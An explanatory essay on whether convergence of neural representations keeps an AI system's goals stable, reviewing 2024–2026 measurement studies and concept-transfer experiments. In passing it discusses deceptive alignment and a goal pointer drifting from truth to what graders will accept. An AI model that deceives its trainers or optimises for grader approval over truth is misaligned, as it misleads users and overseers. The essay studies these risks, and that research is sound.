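# Does representational convergence keep an AI's goals stable as it grows more capable?

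## What is the argument from shared representations to stable goals?

Representational convergence is the claim that different neural networks, as they become more capable, encode the same inputs in increasingly similar ways. Researchers have studied it mostly in vision and language models. It is also the basis of an argument in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. If capable systems all arrive at much the same picture of the world, then a goal that a system acquires early, in terms of concepts it learned early, might keep its meaning after the system has learned much more. This argument leaves several steps unstated.

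### Representations, concepts and goals

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, into long lists of numbers, one list for each layer, where each number is the activity of one artificial neuron. This pattern of activity is the network's representation of the input. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, write it as a function f that assigns to each input x a vector f(x). They then take the inner product of every pair of inputs' vectors, K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = ⟨f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)⟩, and call the result the kernel. A large value means that the network represents the two inputs similarly. Two networks count as aligned (a different sense of the word from alignment of goals) when their kernels agree, even if their individual neurons don't match. For example, their project page describes a language model in which the words "apple" and "orange" are about as close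 together as pictures of an apple and an orange are in a vision model.

Here, a concept is a distinction that a network represents in its internal states and can use in later computation. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that the basic units of a network, which they call features, correspond to directions in the space of activations, meaning weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. If v is the direction for a concept and f(x) is the layer's activations on input x, then v · f(x) is large when the concept applies to x and small when it does not. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, they found neurons that respond to curves of one orientation and others that respond to dog heads at any angle. But they also found a neuron that responds to more than one concept, including cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

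A system's ontology is the set of things, properties and relations it uses to model the world. This is the computer science sense of the word, which Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, distinguishes from the philosophical study of what exists. Ontology refinement happens when a system replaces or subdivides its concepts, as physics did when it moved from atoms to subatomic particles. A system that acts on a model of its environment needs its goals defined in that model's categories. The goal concept is the concept used to define the goal, and the goal pointer is whatever links the system's choices to that concept.

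Suppose developers train a system to give truthful answers, and human graders reward the answers they judge correct. At first the system represents truth crudely, as a single direction v along which "Paris is the capital of France" scores high and "Paris is the capital of Spain" scores low. Training makes the system pick the possible answer with the highest v · f(answer). The goal concept is the system's rough concept of "true", and the goal pointer is the read-out along v.

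As the system learns more, it finds that experts have agreed on things that turned out false, that good evidence can favour a false claim, and that graders make predictable mistakes. It now has at least four concepts in place of one: what is true, what the evidence supports, what experts believe, and what this grader will accept. This is concept splitting, the replacement of one concept by two or more finer ones. The four agree on the capital of France, so the cruder system didn't need to tell them apart there, but they may differ on a disputed medical question.

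The pointer may now pick out what is true, as the developers hoped. It may instead pick out what graders accept, which fits the old rewards at least as well. Or the system may keep reading the same direction v after the activity along v has come to represent something else. A change of target counts as re-targeting even if the pointer itself has not changed. The ontology identification problem is how to specify a goal so that it keeps picking out the same things in the world through such changes. The optimistic argument gives a reason to expect the first outcome without anyone explicitly solving that problem.

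### Where the optimism comes from

Part of the argument comes from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. Olah and colleagues made three deliberately speculative claims, one of which, universality, was that analogous features and circuits (groups of features and the connections between them) form across models and tasks. Their evidence came from low-level vision. They found curve detectors, and detectors for boundaries between fine and coarse texture, in AlexNet, InceptionV1 and other image networks, including networks trained on photographs of places instead of objects. They called this evidence anecdotal and left open whether such features were the exception or the rule. They hoped universality would make possible a catalogue of features that carried over between models, so that researchers would not have to start again with each model.

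Huh and colleagues went much further. They hypothesised that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and in different modalities are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They give three reasons to expect this. First, fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so fewer options are open to a general-purpose model. Second, larger models can fit a wider range of functions, so they are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Third, deep networks favour simple solutions, and larger networks favour them more strongly. The implications they draw concern scaling, sharing training data between images and text, translation between modalities, and a possible fall in hallucination and bias, but not stable goals.

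*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) offers a more modest reading of the hypothesis, in which models may converge towards a shared statistical model of whatever structure generates their observations, with no claim about a single underlying reality. This reading would be enough for the argument about goals, which requires only that concepts remain stable.

The connection to goals comes from alignment research. In *Alignment By Default*, John Wentworth (2020) distinguishes between containing information and having it in a usable form. A simulation of every molecule in a forest contains all the information about its trees, but nothing in it is marked as a tree. To use the simulation to grow more trees, someone would first have to specify which patterns of molecules count as trees. Wentworth calls this specification the embedding, and he uses "pointing to" trees, or to human values,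 to mean supplying it. This seems to be easier with trained networks, because in many of them "tree" has a simple embedding, such as one neuron or one direction.

His explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary of a thing that keeps only the information relevant far away from it. Such summaries are useful to any system with limited capacity, whatever its architecture. If human values also have a simple embedding, later training on human feedback could use that embedding. Wentworth, who set out this hope in the most detail, put about 70% on a broad class of predictive systems having a simple embedding of human values, and 10 to 20% on the later training using it. He gave the whole path about a 10% chance of working in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term.

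Others have built on the same idea. *Convergence of abstractions*, a page from the research group Dovetail, describes putting a fairly simple optimiser around a learned world model and pointing it at the model's representation of human values, but adds that this is far from a sufficient plan for safe superintelligence. In *Deceptive Alignment is &lt;1% Likely by Default*, Wheaton argues that deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well in training for the sake of some other goal, is very unlikely if the system understands the intended goal before it becomes significantly goal-directed. If this argument works, it shows how a system could reach the right goal at one point in its history, but not whether that goal would survive the next change of ontology.

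### The six premises

Written out, the inference from shared representations to stable goals runs as follows.

1. Representations grow more alike as networks become more capable.
2. The likeness holds for individual concepts, and for the uses that a goal makes of them.
3. It continues beyond the range of capability that researchers have tested.
4. When a system refines a concept, its new ontology contains an identifiable successor to the old concept.
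5. The system's goal follows that successor.
6. Any mismatch that remains stays harmless when the system optimises hard.

The argument needs all six premises to be true. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it were true, would give all six together a chance of about 26%. A false premise would remove this reason for thinking that goals stay stable, but it would not show that they drift.

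Premise 1 has the most measurements behind it, although *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) challenges them on technical grounds. The argument must also move from premise 1 to individual concepts, a step that is easy to miss. Olah and colleagues saw the difficulty in their own field, where a detector for fur texture and a detector for dogs' bodies could be highly correlated across photographs and still be importantly different features. A system whose goal concerned dogs would behave very differently depending on which detector its goal pointed to. "What is the case" and "what the grader will accept" are likewise correlated but different. Philosophers call a general form of this the disjunction problem: if a state responds to A, and also to B when B looks like A, its responses alone do not settle whether it stands for A or for "A or B". *The Concept of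 Representation in ML* argues that covariance-based methods, including those used to support the Platonic hypothesis, cannot resolve this problem.

Concepts might also converge on average but diverge where goals need them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI risk, took roughly this position in a comment on Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024). He would not be surprised to find recognisable thoughts about electrons in an advanced AI. He expects less overlap in concepts to do with action, and least in what he calls reflective concepts, such as "easy to understand", whose boundaries depend partly on the mind that uses them. He considers human values heavily reflective. Another commenter answered that human behaviour depends on what people value, so a system that predicts people well should represent their values fairly explicitly. That seems a good answer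 about representation. But the same commenter saw little reason, by default, for the AI's own values to be related to that representation in a way we would like, so the answer does not strengthen premise 5.

Extrapolation (premise 3) is a problem partly because the proposed explanations of convergence have limits. On Wentworth's account, systems use natural abstractions because they lack the capacity to track every molecule. He thinks no real system will escape that constraint any time soon, which is plausible, but his account implies that the pressure towards shared concepts could weaken as capacity grows.

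Premise 4 requires something to determine which concept in the new ontology succeeds the old one, even if the new ontology is richer and still has room for the old concept. In the truthfulness example, there are four candidates. The problem can also arise without a scientific revolution. *Ontology identification*, a page from Yudkowsky's reference site Arbital, uses the toy goal of making diamonds to argue that a system would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it found new physics underneath them.

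Even if a concept has a clear successor, the goal still has to transfer to it. Wentworth and Yudkowsky disagree about concepts but hold similar views on this point. Yudkowsky wrote that he doubts that machine learning can robustly point an AI in any direction its builders intend, even where an adequate mapping into the AI's ontology exists at training time. Wentworth replied that he does not expect that style of training to do it either, and that his hopes mostly lie elsewhere.

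Premise 6 concerns how hard the system optimises for its goal. A pointer that slightly favours convincing answers over true ones may cause no trouble when the system chooses among three ordinary drafts. If it searches through millions, the top-scoring answer is much more likely to be convincing but false. In the doom scenario Wentworth sketches for a world without natural abstractions, disaster comes at this stage, when a powerful agent applies enough optimisation pressure to break the translation of human concepts.

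### Two models compared, or one model before and after

Most of the evidence for convergence comes from comparing separately trained models of different sizes or abilities, but the conclusion about goals concerns a single model before and after further learning. These comparisons are easy to confuse because both involve a weaker and a stronger network.

Rotating all of a network's activation vectors by the same rotation Q preserves every inner product, since ⟨Qf(xᵢ), Qf(xⱼ)⟩ = ⟨f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)⟩, so a similarity score computed from the kernel still indicates a perfect match. But a read-out fixed along v now returns v · Qf(x). After a quarter-turn, the direction that used to track truth might track how formal a sentence is. This does no harm between separately trained models, because nobody moves a read-out from one to the other without refitting it. Within one model, however, the goal pointer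 is already in place when the representation shifts. Further training may well adjust the two together, since it also changes the later layers that use the representation, but a kernel-based score cannot show whether it has.

Even if all capable models end up near the same representation, a model's earlier and later states are close to each other only if the earlier state was already near that common endpoint. Huh and colleagues sum up their comparison of 78 vision models with the line "all strong models are alike, each weak model is weak in its own way." A goal that forms early does so while the model is still weak and its concepts are most likely to be idiosyncratic. For such a model, convergence means moving away from the representation in which the goal first formed.

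A single model starts each round of learning from its old weights, and that continuity might preserve a direction better than convergence between separate models would suggest. Huh and colleagues offer little evidence on this. Their most relevant result concerns CLIP, a vision model trained on images with their captions. CLIP matches language models better than other vision models do, but the match weakens after CLIP is fine-tuned on a standard image-classification task. Because this result compares CLIP with language models, it does not show how far CLIP moved from its own earlier representation.

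Developers also replace old models with new ones trained from scratch, and in that case it is right to compare separate models. But the new model's weights don't contain the old pointer, so someone has to install the goal again. Wentworth said explicitly that his argument was about aligning one AI at one time. For later systems, he relied on the aligned AI to help design its successors, and he thought a way to translate a known embedding of human values into each new system would be useful.

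## Do representations become more alike as models grow?

Researchers disagree about premise 1, that representations grow more alike as networks become more capable. Much of the disagreement is about how to measure similarity, because the two most common scores can give quite different results for the same pair of networks.

### Two scores for likeness

Mutual k-NN compares neighbours. Feed the same n inputs to networks A and B. For each input i, let N_A(i) be the k other inputs whose vectors lie nearest to i's vector in A, and let N_B(i) be the same list for B. The score is the average overlap between the two lists:

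mutual k-NN = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

A score of 1 means that every input has the same k neighbours in both networks. Two unrelated networks would still share some neighbours by chance, scoring k/(n − 1) on average.

CKA (centered kernel alignment) compares the two networks' whole kernels, their tables of inner products. Subtract the average vector from all of a network's vectors, then compute the table, and call the results K̄ for network A and L̄ for network B. Then

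CKA = Σᵢⱼ K̄ᵢⱼ L̄ᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ K̄ᵢⱼ² · Σᵢⱼ L̄ᵢⱼ²)

This score also runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the two tables are identical except for an overall scale factor. When it uses plain inner products, it is called linear CKA.

Suppose each network represents four inputs by a single number. Network A puts apple at 0, orange at 1, car at 5 and bus at 6. Network B puts apple at 0, orange at 2, car at 3 and bus at 7. With k = 1, the two fruits in A are each other's nearest neighbours, and so are the two vehicles. In B, apple is nearest to orange and bus is nearest to car, but orange and car are nearest to each other. Apple and bus have the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so two of the four inputs match and mutual k-NN is 0.5, compared with 0.33 expected by chance.

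To compute CKA, we first subtract the mean, which is 3 in both networks, leaving −3, −2, 2, 3 for A and −3, −1, 0, 4 for B. The products of matching entries add up to 23, and the squares add up to 26 in each network. With only one dimension, linear CKA is the squared correlation, 23²/(26 × 26), or about 0.78. It is fairly high because the overall layout is similar, with apple at one end and bus at the other in both networks. The scores can also differ in the opposite direction. If a network stretched long distances far more than short ones without changing their order, every neighbour list would stay the same while CKA could fall.

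### The 2024 result

Huh and colleagues first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend, even between models of the same modality. They then chose mutual k-NN because CKA counts the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, which may not matter much. That reason is sensible, but the best-known evidence for convergence still uses a score they picked after a different score had shown little convergence.

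Their vision experiment measured neighbour overlap on 1,000 photographs of places, with k = 10, and sorted the 78 models by how many of 19 image-classification tasks each could solve. Models that solved more tasks had more similar representations. But 60 of the models were ResNets (a standard image architecture) trained with contrastive objectives, which teach a network to tell matching pairs of images from mismatched ones. These 60 differed mainly in their training images, some of which were synthetic. The weak models' representations may therefore have differed partly because of their training images rather than their low capability.

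The experiment that made the hypothesis famous compared vision models with language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. Huh and colleagues gave the vision model 1,024 images from Wikipedia and the language model their captions, then scored how often the two models' lists of ten nearest neighbours agreed. Nobody knew in advance which layers should match, so the researchers computed the score for every pair of layers and kept the highest. The better a language model was at predicting web text, the more its neighbours agreed with those of the vision models, and the relation was roughly linear.

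The highest score was 0.16, well above the chance level of about 0.01, but the two models still shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a sign of major differences. They suspected that captions with little detail explained part of the gap. On their project page, they note that the word "apple" leaves out whether the fruit is red or green. When they gave the language models denser captions, the scores rose.

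### Why bigger networks score higher by chance

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić showed that a network's size can raise its similarity score even when there is no real similarity, and they identified two causes.

One is width, the number of dimensions in a layer. Take two unrelated networks, A and B, with d_A and d_B independent, equal-variance dimensions. The true correlation between any dimension of A and any dimension of B is zero, but a correlation measured on n inputs will be slightly off zero by chance. The squares of all d_A × d_B measured correlations add up to d_A·d_B/(n − 1) on average. CKA divides this sum by each network's similarity to itself, which leaves a chance level that grows roughly as d/n, the ratio of width to inputs. That ratio went as high as 8 in the comparisons that Gröger and colleagues repeated, so the chance level was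 far from negligible. For mutual k-NN, the chance level is k/(n − 1) whatever the width, or about 0.01 with ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs.

Depth is the other cause. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 layer pairs, and two with 48 layers each have 2,304. The highest of 2,304 chance scores will usually be higher than the highest of 144. Gröger and colleagues proved that the expected maximum can exceed the average chance score by at most an amount proportional to √(log M), where M is the number of layer pairs. They also simulated networks made of noise, and the highest CKA score was clearly higher with 128 layers than with 2. Since more capable models tend to be wider and deeper, either effect could produce a trend that looks like convergence.

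Their correction is a permutation test. Shuffle the captions so that each image has a random partner, and compute the score again. Repeat this many times, and let τ be the value that only 5% of the scores exceed. The calibrated score is

s_cal = max((s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0)

so that anything within the range of luck becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1. If the reported score is a maximum over layer pairs, the correction must include that step too. Each shuffle applies the same reordering to all the layers of one model, and the researcher takes the maximum again.

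Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model has a raw score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.40, while a large one has a raw score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.52. The calibrated scores are 0.10/0.60 and 0.08/0.48, both about 0.17, so the apparent gain from size disappears.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using the original 1,024 images and captions. The correlation between linear CKA and the ranking of language models by capability fell from 0.86 before calibration to 0.45 after it. The correlation for Procrustes distance, which measures how well one set of points fits another after rotation, fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while the correlation for mutual k-NN stayed near 0.85. They found the same contrast between the measures when they compared video models with language models.

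They also tested a version of CKA that uses only short distances, and it showed no alignment after calibration. The models' representations matched in which inputs were neighbours but not in how far apart those neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic version, since representations with the same full geometry would also share neighbourhoods, but not necessarily the other way round. They describe the global trend as largely gone, although a correlation of 0.45 is well above zero.

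The kind of similarity that models preserve as they grow matters for goals. A goal concept that works by resemblance to known examples ("answers like these") depends on little more than keeping the same neighbours. One that works by a threshold along a direction also depends on distances, because stretching the space can move borderline cases across the threshold.

### Ten neighbours among 15 million

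What counts as "local" in the Aristotelian hypothesis depends on how many items the collection contains. With 1,024 inputs, a list of ten neighbours covers the nearest 1%. If only a dozen of those inputs are vehicles, two models can agree on a car's neighbours by agreeing that it is a vehicle. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this by keeping the original 1,024 items as queries and enlarging the collection from which the neighbours came, first to a million items and then to 15 million.

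The overlap between DINOv2, a vision model, and OpenLLaMA, a language model, fell from 0.135 to 0.008 at k = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 at k = 1. Both models were finding closer matches than before, but different ones. Both matches can be reasonable. In the paper's illustration, the vision model finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same model of car.

A score of 0.008 is still thousands of times the chance level, which at that size is below one in a million. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every level of detail, so scoring above chance while sharing about 1% of neighbours is a sign of partial, coarse agreement. When they set k to n/100, so that it grew with the collection, the score stayed stable. They concluded that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

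They object to the "local" result of Gröger and colleagues for the same reason. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about n/100, which lies within the coarse range. They read the local agreement that survived calibration and the global agreement that mostly vanished as reflecting the same rough overlap. The objection seems right about the word "local", but it doesn't explain why the trend in the local score survived calibration better than the trend in the global score.

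The same experiment also gave some of the best evidence for the optimist. Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection in the same way for pairs of models within one modality, such as the 3-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OpenLLaMA, or DINOv2 and the vision half of CLIP. These pairs still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. So adding candidates does not automatically make scores collapse, and models that learn from the same kind of data do represent fine detail similarly.

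The argument about goals mostly concerns pairs of language models. A developer who worries whether a goal will survive is usually thinking of a language model and a more capable one, so poor agreement with an image model does little to weaken the optimistic case. In a further test on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, Koepke and colleagues gave six language models detailed descriptions of the pictures and checked whether the models ranked pairs of pictures within a single category in the same order of similarity. The rank correlations between the language models were 0.94 to 0.98, even across model families.

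A score of 0.35 to 0.62 still leaves roughly four to six of every ten neighbours different. The models may also agree because they learned from much the same human-made data, rather than because they became more capable. And the scores measure how similar particular pairs of models are, while premise 1 claims that similarity rises.

### Do newer models continue the trend?

On the original 1,024 items, Koepke and colleagues reproduced the finding that similarity rises with language ability. On a million items with k = 10, the differences between language models shrank and the trend disappeared, but it returned at k = n/100. So the agreement between modalities that grows with capability is coarse.

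They also checked whether the line through the 2024 data predicted later models. Of the 55 language models they evaluated, they looked at those that beat Llama-3-70B, the strongest model in the original study, on at least one benchmark. When they measured capability by commonsense completion or text prediction, the old trend partly continued. When they used tests of reasoning and knowledge, the old line predicted the new models' similarity to DINOv2 worse than guessing the average would have, and that similarity seemed to level off. Removing the models with instruction tuning or reasoning training made no difference. They held the vision side fixed, though, so similarity could still rise when language and vision models improve together.

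Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* that poor captions hide much of the trend. They compared 21 language models with DINOv3, a newer vision model. On the Wikipedia captions, which are short and noisy, the language models' similarity to DINOv3 had a correlation of 0.46 with their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. On DOCCI, a set of photographs with long, careful descriptions, the correlation was 0.66 both before and after calibration. It was still 0.59 when they cut the descriptions to a tenth of their length, so length was not the main reason for the higher correlation.

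That is decent evidence that the trend is real on clean data, but it doesn't quite contradict the levelling off. A correlation across 21 models of very different ability can be strong even if similarity has stopped rising among the best few, and Herbst and colleagues used ten neighbours among 1,024 items, which is again the coarse setting. They also found no significant correlation between similarity and scores on GSM8K, a test of mathematical word problems. They attribute this to vision and language models sharing knowledge about the visible world, which arithmetic hardly depends on.

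Most of the concepts people would use to state an AI's goals aren't visible either. Huh and colleagues gave "I believe in the freedom of speech" as an example of something easy to write but hard to convey in an image. "True" and "the grader will accept this" are also hard to convey that way. Image–caption tests can show that models represent cars and kitchens similarly, but inferring anything about honesty from those tests takes a further step.

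### Relations, distances and the choice of layer

Two replies in the autumn of 2026 returned to the split between local and global. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) pointed out that mutual k-NN and CKA differ in two respects. Mutual k-NN is local and depends only on which inputs are related, while CKA is global and also depends on how strongly they are related. To separate these differences, they needed a score that was global but ignored distances.

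They used minimum spanning trees, which link all n inputs with n − 1 connections of the smallest possible total length. They built one tree for each network, then counted the share of connections that appeared in both networks' trees. On the same 204 pairs of models, this overlap generally rose with capability after calibration, much as mutual k-NN did. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the pairs.

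You et al. then tested whether models also agree on distances. They kept the same shared neighbours and connections, but gave each one less weight the more its length differed between the two networks. At a setting where a 10% mismatch cuts the weight to about 0.39, the neighbour score kept 39% of its original value and the tree score 35%. At a stricter setting, where even a 1% mismatch cuts the weight to about 0.37, both scores kept less than 6%. A stricter test inevitably lowers the scores, but more importantly, their rise with capability also flattened, both locally and globally. They concluded that models converge on which things are related, at both scales, and much less on how far apart those things are.

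Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, doubt the global half of that conclusion. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, so two networks that agree on nearest neighbours will share much of their trees. In the vision–language pairs they examined, these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the shared links. The remaining links, which join separate clusters, matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that the match grew with model size. The tree result therefore adds less evidence beyond mutual k-NN than it first seems to.

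Their more important criticism is of how CKA is calibrated. The chance level of CKA for a pair of layers depends on how many dimensions each layer effectively uses. The highest score after shuffling sets the threshold for the whole model, and it tends to come from the layers that spread their activity over the most dimensions. The best real match may be between other layers, so a larger model with one very spread-out layer could score lower even if that match had improved.

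Shi and colleagues tested this in four families of language models. The table gives the rank correlation, averaged over the vision models, between model size and the maximum CKA score over layers.

| Language models | Parameters | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
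| Pythia | 70 million to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend vanished or reversed in the families where the chance level grew at least as fast as the raw score, and it persisted in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. They concluded that global convergence remains an open question.

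That verdict seems fair, partly because their own results are messy. They had predicted that calibrating each layer pair before taking the maximum would preserve the LLaMA-1 trend, but it reversed to −0.88. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA rows have only three model sizes each, too few for statistical significance. The results also depended heavily on whether extreme activations were trimmed before comparing vectors, as Huh and colleagues had done. The BLOOMZ trends at middle depth were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for mutual k-NN with trimming, and −1.00 and −0.92 without it. A reversal that large should lower confidence in either score as a simple measure of convergence.

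Shi and colleagues also argue that part of the collapse Koepke and colleagues reported may come from the change of scale, because adding candidates while k stays fixed makes the comparison finer. They measured how quickly the overlap fell as they enlarged a set of photographs from 256 to 16,384. By their median slopes, a tenfold increase in photographs leaves about 27% of the score for a vision–language pair, 62% for two vision models, and 98% for two copies of the same small language model trained from different random starting points. The ordering agrees with Koepke and colleagues' findings, and the 98% figure is encouraging for stability between models that share a design.

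More data does not guarantee that two networks will agree on the distances between inputs. Suppose a network's last step multiplies its representation h by a matrix W. For any invertible matrix V, replacing h with Vh and W with WV⁻¹ can change those distances but leaves every output the same, so the task doesn't determine which version the network learns. Shi and colleagues studied this in linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress an input and reconstruct it. With plain gradient descent, none of 48 pairs of runs met their standard for agreement on distances at any finite sample size. With weight decay, which penalizes large weights, agreement became reliable from about 4,000 examples. Some of their predictions failed in more realistic image networks, where runs without weight decay agreed on neighbours more often than expected. Still, the result suggests that the training method,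 and not only scale, affects how alike two networks become.

### A score of 0.99 that misses the goal

All these scores summarise a whole space, but a goal may depend on one direction in it. Suppose networks A and B each have 100 independent dimensions, all with a variance of 1, and agree exactly on 99 of them. The hundredth dimension carries the goal concept in A and something unrelated in B.

With many inputs, linear CKA depends only on covariances. It equals the sum of the squared covariances between A's dimensions and B's, divided by the product of the same quantity's square root within A and within B:

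CKA = ‖Cov(A, B)‖² / (‖Cov(A)‖ · ‖Cov(B)‖)

where ‖·‖² means the sum of the squared entries. Each shared dimension contributes 1 to the top and the unrelated one contributes 0, so the top is 99. Within each network there are 100 ones, whose sum has the square root 10. The result is 99/(10 × 10) = 0.99.

A read-out of the hundredth dimension in B would have zero correlation with the goal concept, even though nobody would see a similarity score of 0.99 as a warning sign. Calibration would not help, because the similarity is real. Mutual k-NN would also drop a little, but by the same amount whichever dimension the networks disagreed on. Neither score can distinguish the loss of the goal concept from the loss of a trivial detail about image backgrounds.

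The example assumes equal variance, but the score would fall even less if the goal dimension varied less than the others, because CKA weights each dimension by its variance squared. If the goal dimension had a hundredth of the others' variance, losing it would lower the score by about one part in a million. A concept that separates "true" from "the grader will accept this" may well vary this little, because the two agree on most statements. In the ImageNet comparison by Koepke and colleagues, the three largest directions of variation carried 80% of the weight in CKA. Agreement between vision and language models on the full ranking of distances was highest with only those three, at 0.75, and fell to 0.55 with the rest included. Koepke and colleagues checked that the smaller directions were not just noise.

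In the same example, if the two networks shared only the goal dimension and differed on the other 99, CKA would be 0.01 even though the goal concept matched perfectly. Something similar may be true of vision and language models. Herbst and colleagues found that about 100 dimensions captured most of the agreement between them, out of the language models' 1,536 to 5,120. A CKA score, whether high or low, is therefore weak evidence of whether a particular concept has been kept.

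### How much of premise 1 to accept

Premise 1 is reasonable if "more alike" means that models represent broad categories more similarly as they become more capable. The neighbour trend remained after calibration, and Herbst and colleagues found it again with newer models and better captions. The sensitivity to trimming and the levelling off on reasoning benchmarks are reasons for some caution even about this claim. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space (2026)* adds a newer kind of support by finding that the directions that push vision and language models towards particular words mostly match after a single rotation.

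The evidence does not give the same support to the stronger reading, that capable models are approaching one common geometry in which distances and fine distinctions agree. It doesn't refute that reading either, at least within a modality, where agreement on fine detail is already substantial. The most useful measurement for the argument would compare language models of increasing capability with one another on a dense collection of inputs, to see whether agreement on fine detail rises. These studies mostly measured the trend in agreement between modalities and the level of agreement within them.

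For the system trained to give truthful answers, the well-supported version of premise 1 offers modest assurance. A more capable successor will probably still represent medical questions separately from recipes, and claims about France near other claims about France. It might not keep the direction along which true answers differ from acceptable ones, and only a test of that concept could show whether it does.

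## Do individual concepts carry over from one model to another?

Premise 2 is that the similarity between models extends to individual concepts and their use in goals. To test this, researchers can find the direction that represents a concept such as truthfulness in model A, translate it into model B's coordinates, and check whether it still works there. Unlike a similarity score for the whole space, this test would show whether that one concept had been lost.

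Researchers can use such a direction as a probe, which scores how strongly the concept is present in a text's activations. They can also use it as a steering direction, adding it to the activations to push the model's behaviour towards the concept. Probes carry over between models fairly well, but steering directions do so less reliably.

### Translating a direction

Comparing two models' activations number by number makes no sense. The models often have different numbers of dimensions, and the seventh number in one has no particular connection with the seventh number in the other. Researchers therefore feed both models the same sentences and fit an affine map, a matrix plus a constant vector, that predicts one model's activations from the other's:

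h_B ≈ M h_A + b

Here h_A and h_B are the two models' activations on the same text. A separate map, h_A ≈ R h_B + c, approximates A's activations from B's. R is not the inverse of M, and M has no inverse when the models have different numbers of dimensions.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) used Wikipedia sentences to fit maps between three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. The sentences carry no labels for the concept being transferred. A direction for that concept can therefore work in a second model only if both models encode the concept along directions that the maps can match using ordinary text alone.

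Probes and steering directions need different translation rules. A steering direction δ is a displacement, which moves A's state from h_A to h_A + δ. The mapped state then moves by

M(h_A + δ) + b − (M h_A + b) = Mδ

so the forward map carries a steering direction. A probe w is a recipe for turning A's state into a score, w · h_A. Model B has no h_A, so the recipe must start by estimating it from h_B:

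w · (R h_B + c) = (Rᵀw) · h_B + w · c

The last term shifts every score equally and doesn't affect the ranking. So the probe becomes Rᵀw, which uses the reverse map, transposed.

Suppose B stores the same two numbers as A, except that it doubles the first one, so that h_B = (2a₁, a₂). A push of (1, 1) in A corresponds to a push of (2, 1) in B. But a probe that adds a₁ and a₂ must halve B's first number before adding, so its weights in B are (½, 1). Carrying the probe over by the steering rule would give it weights (2, 1) and a result of 4a₁ + a₂, which gives a₁ four times the correct weight. If B were only a rotated copy of A, both rules would give the same answer.

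The choice of rule makes a large difference in real models. When Sadeghi and Becker used the proper rule to transfer probes into Gemma-3-12B, the transferred probes kept 86 to 91% of the above-chance performance of Gemma's own probes. With the steering rule, they kept between −10% and 17%, which is close to guessing.

### From small models to larger ones

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) studied pairs of models from the same family: Pythia with 70 and 160 million parameters, GPT-2 small and medium, and Gemma-2 with 2 and 9 billion. Stitching joins the lower layers of one model to the upper layers of another through a fitted map. They trained a map from the smaller model to the larger together with a map back, using a penalty that pushed each to undo the other, and then measured how well the joined model predicted text.

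GPT-2 small has a prediction loss of 3.07 and GPT-2 medium has a loss of 2.77, where lower is better. When a linear map connected the small model's lower layers to the medium model's upper layers, the joined model had a loss of 3.08, no better than the small model alone. In the other two model families, the joined model did worse than the smaller model. This is unsurprising, because a linear map cannot add distinctions that are missing from the smaller model's representations.

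The reverse join is more relevant to whether an old goal could carry over to a new system. When the larger model's lower layers fed the smaller model's upper layers, the loss was 8 to 17% higher than the smaller model's own. So a linear map seems able to extract, from the larger model's activations, most of the information that the smaller model's upper layers use.

Chen and colleagues then transferred individual directions between models. They trained probes on the smaller Pythia model and applied them unchanged to the larger one, through the downward map. Averaged over eight classification tasks, these probes were about as accurate as probes trained on the larger model. For steering, they used the Gemma pair and tested whether a direction for, say, German would make the other model answer in German when the prompt didn't request it. On average it did, but the results fell into two groups,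 with some languages transferring almost fully and others hardly at all. More common languages tended to transfer better. Directions for following formatting instructions gave weaker results. Because the probes and the steering directions were tested on different pairs of models, we can't tell from this study which carries over better.

They also used sparse autoencoders to study what kinds of features transfer between models. These are auxiliary networks that express a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. A dictionary transferred from a small model to a larger one did better than a random one, but it needed further training to match one built for the larger model, partly because its features can span only as many dimensions as the small model has.

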